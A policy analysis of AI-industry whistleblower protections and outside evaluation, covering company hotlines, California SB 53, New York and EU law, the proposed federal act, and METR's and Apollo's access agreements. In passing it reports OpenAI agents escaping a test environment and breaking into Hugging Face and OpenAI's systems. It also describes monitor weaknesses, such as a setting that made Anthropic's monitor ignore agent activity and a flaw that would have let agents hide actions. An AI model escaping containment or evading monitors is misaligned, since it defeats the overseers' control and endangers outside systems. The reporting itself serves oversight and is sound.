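OpenAI's January 2026 policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. When an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and to update the employee within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances. It checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest. After some kinds of cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated. These time targets are an improvement, because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute the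 previous November that it had no specific deadlines.

None of those deadlines applies to an AI safety concern, so an employee who reports that a model might help someone build a weapon can't count on news within a month, as they could if they reported a padded expense claim. For safety concerns, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, and it tells the employee when the review is over. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

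OpenAI's reason for the difference is that an investigator can usually establish whether someone falsified an expense claim, while people can disagree about a model's safety even when they accept the same facts. OpenAI thinks such disagreements are often best discussed in ordinary meetings, but that doesn't explain why the company cannot promise a reply by a certain date.

The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose, and therefore which procedure applies. OpenAI could solve this by applying the misconduct deadlines until it knows whether the breach was intentional.

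The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the rules behind the October 2026 dismissals were clear, though the policy does not mention Signal. Contractors must first report misconduct to the firm that employs them, which may fear losing OpenAI's business, unless the misconduct involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

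Anthropic told the institute in November 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was not public. It has since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but AIWI notes that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its scaling policy would presumably have to use the alert system or the forum.

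Google DeepMind reported the best deadlines of the four. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to a regulator. Outsiders cannot check these claims against the internal policies. Google counts its public code of conduct as a published whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute does not.

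xAI told the institute that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. An evaluator with a serious concern about a lawful product would therefore fall outside it. None of the four companies said its policy set out specific remedies for an employee who suffers retaliation, such as compensation or getting her job back.

Survey answers can also make a policy sound more generous than it is. When asked about disclosures to outsiders, such as journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the option that described them as broadly protected. It added in a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. Its 2026 policy promises protection for reports to authorities but lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Only an appendix on European law says that disclosures to the media may be protected, in limited circumstances.

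### Scores for speaking up

In their assessment of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on "speak-up culture". One researcher scored the governance criteria from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed the results for consistency. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, got 90%. Microsoft and xAI got 75%, OpenAI got 25%, and almost all the rest got 10% or less.

These scores measure what a company promises in one document, not its broader culture. OpenAI lost marks because its framework doesn't promise to prohibit retaliation, although a separate company policy strictly forbids it. xAI scored three times as high with a whistleblowing policy that isn't public. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

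Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the researchers graded version 2.2 of its scaling policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A company could still learn from a low score, since employees who want to report a breach of the framework may look for protection in the framework itself.

### What a quiet hotline means

Few reports to a company's hotline can mean that the company has few problems, or that employees distrust the hotline or don't know it exists. For example, a company with forty serious problems whose staff report four of them would receive half as many reports as a company with ten serious problems whose staff report eight.

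The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish those policies, so it is not a neutral source, but companies could easily test the claim by asking staff in an anonymous survey where they would take a safety concern and what they think would happen next. If most cannot name the channel, the company needs to publicise it, but more publicity won't help if they already know the channel and expect trouble for using it.

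*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the best-known research on the subject, found that companies whose employees made more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. This suggests that a busy hotline can be a good sign. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from roughly a thousand listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, a hotline supplier whose software Anthropic also uses.

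One explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Another is that well-run companies may have more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits, in which case encouraging more reports would not by itself prevent lawsuits. The study also covered ordinary business complaints, many of them about personnel matters, and lawsuits are a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe. The finding still gives boards good reason not to take a lack of reports as reassurance, and not to reward managers for receiving few complaints.

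### When a channel contains a complaint

A company can use an internal channel to contain a complaint without resolving it. The employee waits for the review to finish while the product launches. If she then goes public, the company can say she should have been patient. Microsoft's response to Jones was somewhat similar. It publicly advised him to use internal channels after closing his internal report within a day.

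OpenAI's compliance team can close a safety concern after determining that the right people made the decision. This may be appropriate, since the channel is meant to deliver the employee's finding intact to whoever decides, and a compliance officer who could overrule the chief executive could veto launches. But the employee may learn only that the people she disagrees with have considered her view and still disagree.

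An employee's best protection against having a concern contained inside the company is the right to report it outside. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to an outside authority at any time without informing the company, but AIWI notes that internal policies generally do not give employees rights they can enforce in court. AIWI also cites research that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone is not evidence of this. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would account for more than 90% of the cases even if internal reporting were slightly safer.

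An outside reviewer could check whether a company's reporting channel works. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that employees may tell such a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management, though some may censor themselves. The company could also publish how many safety concerns it received, how long it took to answer them and how many changed a decision. If a hundred concerns over three years had changed no decisions, employees would have good reason to suspect that the channel was used to contain concerns.

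### Anonymity in a small team

Anonymity works well when any of a thousand employees could have written a report, but very few people may know about a safety finding. Suppose only four people have seen a chatbot's test results. If one is on leave and another has argued for the launch, their manager will have two suspects when he hears of the complaint, and he may punish the wrong one.

OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can send the reporter questions through the hotline without learning who they are. These protections help against a technical search, but software cannot stop a manager from working out who the reporter is from the information in the report.

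The person who complained is harder to identify when more people know about the finding, as they do at Anthropic when it shares its unredacted Risk Reports with staff. The examiner can also request the same test records from several teams, as if for a routine audit, so that her questions do not reveal that anyone complained. She should later check whether all four members of the team have been treated fairly, because the manager may have guessed wrong about who complained.

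A company can avoid some of the problem by automatically sending every test result above a certain score straight to the examiner, so that nobody has to decide to report it and the manager has nobody to blame. This works only for tests that produce a score, so it would not have helped the testers who felt that something was slightly off about GPT-4o.

Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. If an evaluator loses her job after complaining anonymously, she will usually have to show that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected she had complained, and a manager who guessed her identity can deny having done so. In a team of four, she may be better off giving her name in confidence to the person examining the complaint and getting a dated receipt.

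## Laws that protect employees who report dangers

An evaluator who distrusts her company's reporting channel may want to take her finding to a regulator, but in much of the United States her employer could lawfully fire her for it. Most whistleblower laws protect reports that somebody has broken the law, and a dangerous AI release may not break any. For example, a company may still be entitled to sell a chatbot that encourages delusional users to stop taking their medication.

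California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe that their information reveals a violation of law, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). This leaves a gap for dangers that break no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only government employees can use it. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, federal protection for private-sector workers is generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, which warnings about AI rarely fit. The "Right to Warn" letter made the same complaint in 2024.

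Lawmakers can close the gap in two ways. They can protect reports of danger even when no one has broken the law, as New York does. Or they can make it illegal to handle the danger carelessly, so that an employee who reports carelessness is reporting a violation. The European Union has mostly taken the second approach, and California's SB 53 does some of each.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the law's special protection to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing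 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model.

A safety evaluator at a frontier developer will usually qualify for protection, but a contractor who does the same tests will not, and neither will an engineer who notices a fault while working on the billing system. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A narrow definition covers the people most likely to understand a danger, but they are not always the first to see it. Such a definition also makes protection depend on how a company divides up its work. Musk has said that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and an engineer there might cite that statement in court to argue for protection.

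Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

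This threshold can exclude the more dangerous of two systems. An agent that is almost certain to cause an accident that kills 30 people would not count as a catastrophic risk. An agent with a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 200 could count, if a court considers 1% "material", even though its expected death toll is only two. The chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medication would not count even if it killed a thousand people, because they would die one at a time and the chatbot would have done none of the three listed things.

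A covered employee can also report that her company has broken the part of SB 53 that regulates frontier developers, for example by failing to follow its own safety framework or by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. She does not have to show that the breach could kill anyone. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this route when they describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. It is probably more useful than reporting a catastrophic danger, since a skipped test is much easier to prove than the probability of a disaster. Other employees can also report such breaches under California's general statute.

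Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report these matters anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, whereas the law entitles some of its employees to monthly updates.

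SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the investigator to be independent of the product. A company could send an evaluator monthly updates while the model she complained about was already in use. Still, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. Developers must display those rights at work or send them to each covered employee every year. From January 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual anonymised report on the disclosures he has reviewed, which may give outsiders their first idea of whether anyone uses the law.

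### Four laws compared

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees in every industry. Before 2022, an employee generally had to show that her employer had actually broken the law and that the violation endangered the public. Now she needs only a reasonable belief that her employer has broken the law or endangered the public.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to write protections into their own laws for people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of that act from August 2026. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who believes her company has neglected a danger may be able to report the neglect as a breach of the law.

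The proposed federal law is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The table compares it with the three that already apply.

| | California SB 53 | New York section 740 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force; current form dates from 2022 | In force; covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not law |
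| Protected people | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants, suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Danger or violation | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Any breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Actual or likely breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Breach of federal law involving AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
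| Permitted recipients | Managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate, attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors and public bodies | Company channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Managers, colleagues with power to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other state remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
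| Arbitration and silence clauses | No contract may prevent these reports; no rule on arbitration | No express rule on either | Employees cannot sign away their rights, even by agreeing in advance to arbitrate | Same as the EU |

The law that protects an employee depends largely on where she works, so New York's statute will rarely help an evaluator in San Francisco.

### An agent that might escape

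OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had foreseen the attack and warned the government might have had no protection. An evaluator testing another AI agent three weeks before its release could face a similar problem if she believes it may also escape and attack outside computers.

If an employee thinks an AI agent could disable hospital systems and kill more than 50 people, and her job is to assess such risks, her legal protection depends mainly on whom she tells.

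| She tells | California SB 53 | New York section 740 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected if she reports a likely breach | Protected if she reasonably believes the company has not responded properly |
| A regulator | Protected if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected, normally after she has tried to tell her employer | Protected if she reports a likely breach | Protected on the same condition as above |
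| An external evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only in limited cases | Not protected |

New York expects an employee to make a good-faith effort to warn her employer before she goes to a public body, so that the employer has a chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some circumstances, including when she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger to the public. If a launch is three weeks away, she would be wise to tell her manager in writing and keep a copy.

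In Europe her difficulty is that the AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. However, the European Commission considers that the duty to manage serious risks from the most capable models applies throughout their life, including development. She could argue, then, that continuing the test without better containment would be a breach, though she could not be sure of winning. She would not face this problem in California, where the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model's development.

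None of the four laws clearly protects an employee who reports a danger to an external evaluator. If her company authorised her to speak to the evaluator, she is just doing her job, but her protection then depends on what the company authorised. What OpenAI had authorised was at issue when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Charlie Bullock of LawAI reasonably doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private safety organisations, since anyone can found one. A narrower rule could protect disclosures to an evaluator the company has already chosen, about the model it has asked that evaluator to test.

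The EU directive is the only one of these laws that protects any disclosures to journalists. The evaluator could go to the press if the authorities had failed to act on her report in time, normally within three months, or if she had reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. An agent that is due to launch in three weeks and might then attack hospitals could well count as such a danger. In the United States, she would be relying on the newspaper to keep her name secret.

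Now suppose she expects much less harm, with the agent stealing customer records from a few shops at a total cost of $20 million. That is far below California's threshold. It may not qualify in New York or under the federal bill either, because their danger provisions cover public safety and health (and, in the bill, national security), which a theft of shopping records may not threaten. Even a $2 billion loss could be disputed in California. It would exceed the property threshold, but the employee must also report a danger to public health or safety.

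An employee is better protected if she can point to a broken rule. In California, she can report that her company skipped a containment test required by its own framework, no matter how small the expected loss. Breaking into someone's computer is also against the law, but the crime generally requires intent, and it is unclear whether a company commits it when its AI agent escapes by accident.

Her protection depends as much on her contract as on the danger. If she were an independent contractor with the same job and evidence, New York's law and the federal bill would cover her but SB 53 would not. If she worked for an outside organisation testing the agent without pay, the federal bill probably would not cover her either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that such evaluators have a contract with their own organisation but not with the developer.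 They want Congress to protect anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This seems right, because an outside evaluator may see exactly what an employee sees, and the developer can punish her organisation by ending its access.

### If the company fires her anyway

If the evaluator works in California and loses her job, she can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding on a temporary order. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she gets her job back within weeks, she may still have time to influence the launch, but compensation two years later would come too late for that.

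The federal bill offers more money. Suppose an employee's salary was $300,000 a year, and she would have received another $1 million in shares during the two years before she won her case. Double back pay for two years' salary would be $1.2 million. If the court also counted the shares as pay, she would get $3.2 million. Gitau and colleagues say case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they ask Congress to mention such equity explicitly.

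They also want the bill to protect employees' immigration status. An employee on a common type of work visa may have only 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or make other arrangements to stay. She could win her case after she has already left the country.

The bill would give an evaluator up to six years to sue, but she would first have to complain to the Department of Labor under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law. Those procedures set a 90-day deadline. A court might find a way to reconcile the two periods, but it would be safer for her to file the complaint within 90 days.

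Companies often require employees to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn what happened. California's SB 53 does not mention arbitration, so a company could try to move a whistleblower's claim out of court. The state could not easily have prevented this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws against such agreements. The federal bill would make an exception to that act.

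SB 53 gives employees stronger protection against contracts that silence them. A frontier developer may not enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the law permits, but a non-disparagement clause could still stop her from criticising the model in a newspaper.

### The federal bill's progress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

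The National Whistleblower Center, one of those groups, considers it particularly significant that the bill covers some dangers as well as illegal conduct. But an employee would have to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. They fear that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

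They overstate the second danger. The bill protects an employee who *reasonably believes* that the company has failed to respond, so a cosmetic response would not necessarily defeat her claim. The wording also creates a problem for an employee who tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, as her company would want, because the company has not yet had time to respond. Congress could solve both problems by deleting the phrase about the company's failure to respond.

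In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They write that the amendment improved on the 2025 bill by covering contractors, but that bill already covered them.

In late September, Grassley then tried to pass the bill faster by seeking unanimous consent before Congress went into recess, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block a bill under this procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its report on a different proposal. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on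 5 November. Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected.

Lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final defence bill on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the amendment remained a possible route. If Congress does not enact the protections by early January, Grassley's bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts openings for bipartisan AI laws but warns that divided government makes their timing uncertain.

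### Could Congress weaken the state laws?

Grassley's bill has no clause displacing state law. If it passed, a Californian evaluator could use it alongside SB 53.

A separate House proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, is a greater threat to state protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026. It included whistleblower protections but would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. States could still have passed laws of general applicability, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

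That exception would probably preserve New York's section 740 and California's general whistleblower statute, since both apply to all kinds of employers. SB 53's employee protections are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier developers. A court might treat them as employment law and leave them in force. But even then, if Congress displaced the rest of SB 53, employees would have no state safety rules left whose violation they could report.

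The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills and put the main safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). According to Lau and colleagues, *Politico* reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

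Grassley's bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. Gitau and colleagues object that an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would therefore have no federal protection. This problem would largely disappear if Congress passed the bill and also replaced the state rules with federal ones. If it replaced the rules without first protecting the people who report breaches, employees could be worse off than they are now.

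### Secrets, mistakes and duplication

The most serious objection to these laws is that they may expose trade secrets. An evaluator who explains how an agent could escape may also reveal how it works. This is a strong reason not to give employees a general right to publish what they know, but a much weaker reason to stop them from reporting to a regulator. California exempts their reports from its public records law. Before sharing a report with another part of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Employees can also reduce the risk by leaving out details of the model's design, since the attorney general may need the test results but will seldom need the design.

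The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

Another objection is that frightened or incompetent employees will make mistaken reports, and some will. A false alarm takes up investigators' time, and a leaked one could hurt a company badly. But if the law protected only correct reports, the evaluator could not safely warn anyone until the agent had attacked someone. The usual compromise is to protect employees who reasonably believe what they report. The EU also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, which seems fair. These rules need not protect bad work either. SB 53, for example, lets a company discipline an employee for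 conduct unrelated to her claim.

New laws duplicate some existing protections, and companies could also object to them on that ground. California has a general whistleblower statute, New York has a broader one, and most large developers already forbid retaliation in their own policies. A Californian evaluator who has found that her company broke its framework may have two state claims when one would be enough. But neither California's general statute nor an unenforceable company policy would protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

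Duplication may be worse for employees than for companies. A company can pay a lawyer to write one policy that meets the strictest standard, but an evaluator has to decide, perhaps in one evening, whether what she has seen is "catastrophic", "substantial and specific" or a breach of a rule she has never read. A single federal minimum would help her if it covered at least as much as the state laws.

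### Financial awards

Under some American laws, whistleblowers can receive money as well as protection. The SEC gives people who provide original information about securities violations between 10% and 30% of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the proceeds.

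These awards seem to encourage reporting. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies, but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies differ from others in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

Grassley's bill includes no awards for whistleblowers. An AI evaluator could get one under the existing programmes only if the danger also involved a kind of fraud those programmes cover. Legal 500 gives the example of AI washing, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, and notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over it. An evaluator might have a claim if her company told investors it had completed safety tests that she knew it had skipped, but she would have none if it had done poor tests and described them honestly.

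Congress could create an award programme for AI whistleblowers, but an award is normally a share of a penalty, and the best safety reports prevent the harm that would have led to a penalty. The penalties may also be too small. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A fixed payment for information that leads a company to repair a serious fault might work better, though officials would have to judge how serious the fault was. They would also need a rule against paying an evaluator who had hidden a fault from her company to sell the information to the government.

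### Acting together

An evaluator with no whistleblower claim may still have protection if she acts with her colleagues. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects two or more employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employee acting alone may also qualify if she speaks for others or is trying to organise them, but not if her complaint is purely personal. If an employer punishes employees for protected activity, they have six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, even if they signed an arbitration agreement. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay.

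The act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses her own judgment in hiring, disciplining or assigning work to others, or in exercising similar powers, so an evaluator who directs a small team may be one without realising it. Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI vice president who opposed adult mode, would almost certainly have been too senior to be covered. Labour law therefore does not protect many of the people whose objections have the most influence inside a company.

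The employees' purpose also matters. In 2004 the Board ruled that the act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned about the patients rather than their own working conditions. The AI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would have faced the same problem if their employers had punished them, since the letter was about regulating AI.

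Attacking the company's product is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes. They were in a dispute with the station at the time, but the leaflets did not mention the dispute.

AI evaluators can sometimes connect the public's safety to their own working conditions. If testers working the hours reported for GPT-4o jointly asked for two more weeks because the work was making them ill and their results unreliable, the National Labor Relations Act would probably protect them. It probably would not if their only reason was that the model might attack a hospital.

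The act is more useful to employees who want better rules for raising concerns. Current OpenAI employees could, for example, jointly repeat the three dismissed researchers' request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. They could argue that they wanted to know what they could be fired for, which is plainly a working condition.

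## Evaluation by people outside the company

An employee who reports a danger risks her job, even where the law protects her. An outside evaluator works for someone else, so the developer cannot fire her or withhold her shares. But it can refuse her access, and if it dislikes her report, it can invite a different evaluator next time.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models over a remote connection before release. They could learn what a model was able to do, but very little about how the company used and supervised it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'.

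In March 2026, a staff member of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents. One weakness was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored it. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which outsiders do not normally have.

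### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways and dependent on it in others. Six questions help to tell which:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluator examine?
4. Who controls publication?
5. Who receives serious findings?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

Payment is the most familiar problem with outside evaluation, but others can matter as much. A company that selects its own evaluator can pick a lenient one without asking anyone to be lenient. If it also chooses what she examines, she may write an honest report about the wrong thing. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if she is unpaid.

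A serious finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. Publishing it can embarrass a company, but only the company's leaders, a court or a regulator can make the company change a product.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR study the agents' behavior. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research conducted the study, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

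METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. That August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to turn down fees.

OpenAI limited the team's inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Because of the limits, METR studied what the agents did and not what OpenAI's managers had known, so its report cannot confirm or refute the claim that two employees had warned executives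 about poor monitoring months earlier.

OpenAI first offered METR's team two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view changed a lot over that time, and that they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra time, but METR had no right to it and would have published a much poorer report without it.

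There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them very long, and the team could not read them all even with six days, so it left much of the reading to AI models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called these models "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

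METR writes in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The report still badly embarrassed OpenAI, so it did not simply protect the company. But METR felt this pressure even though it had taken no fee, which suggests that refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence.

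OpenAI said it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent.

A second project at OpenAI that summer gave the evaluators less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

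### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

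Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI that summer, and they probably took some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders published, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

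METR's access is exceptional even at Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio found something alarming, Anthropic could stop it from telling the public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

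Evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic still selects them. It has compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because banks do not choose their inspectors and cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised "ongoing access". If the company keeps its word, that would remove much of the worry about whether evaluators will be invited back.

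### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether a model could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. It has published its terms, which Thezvi quotes at length. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

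Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties. A company with something to hide could probably cite one of these reasons. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, so readers should at least learn that the evaluation has gaps.

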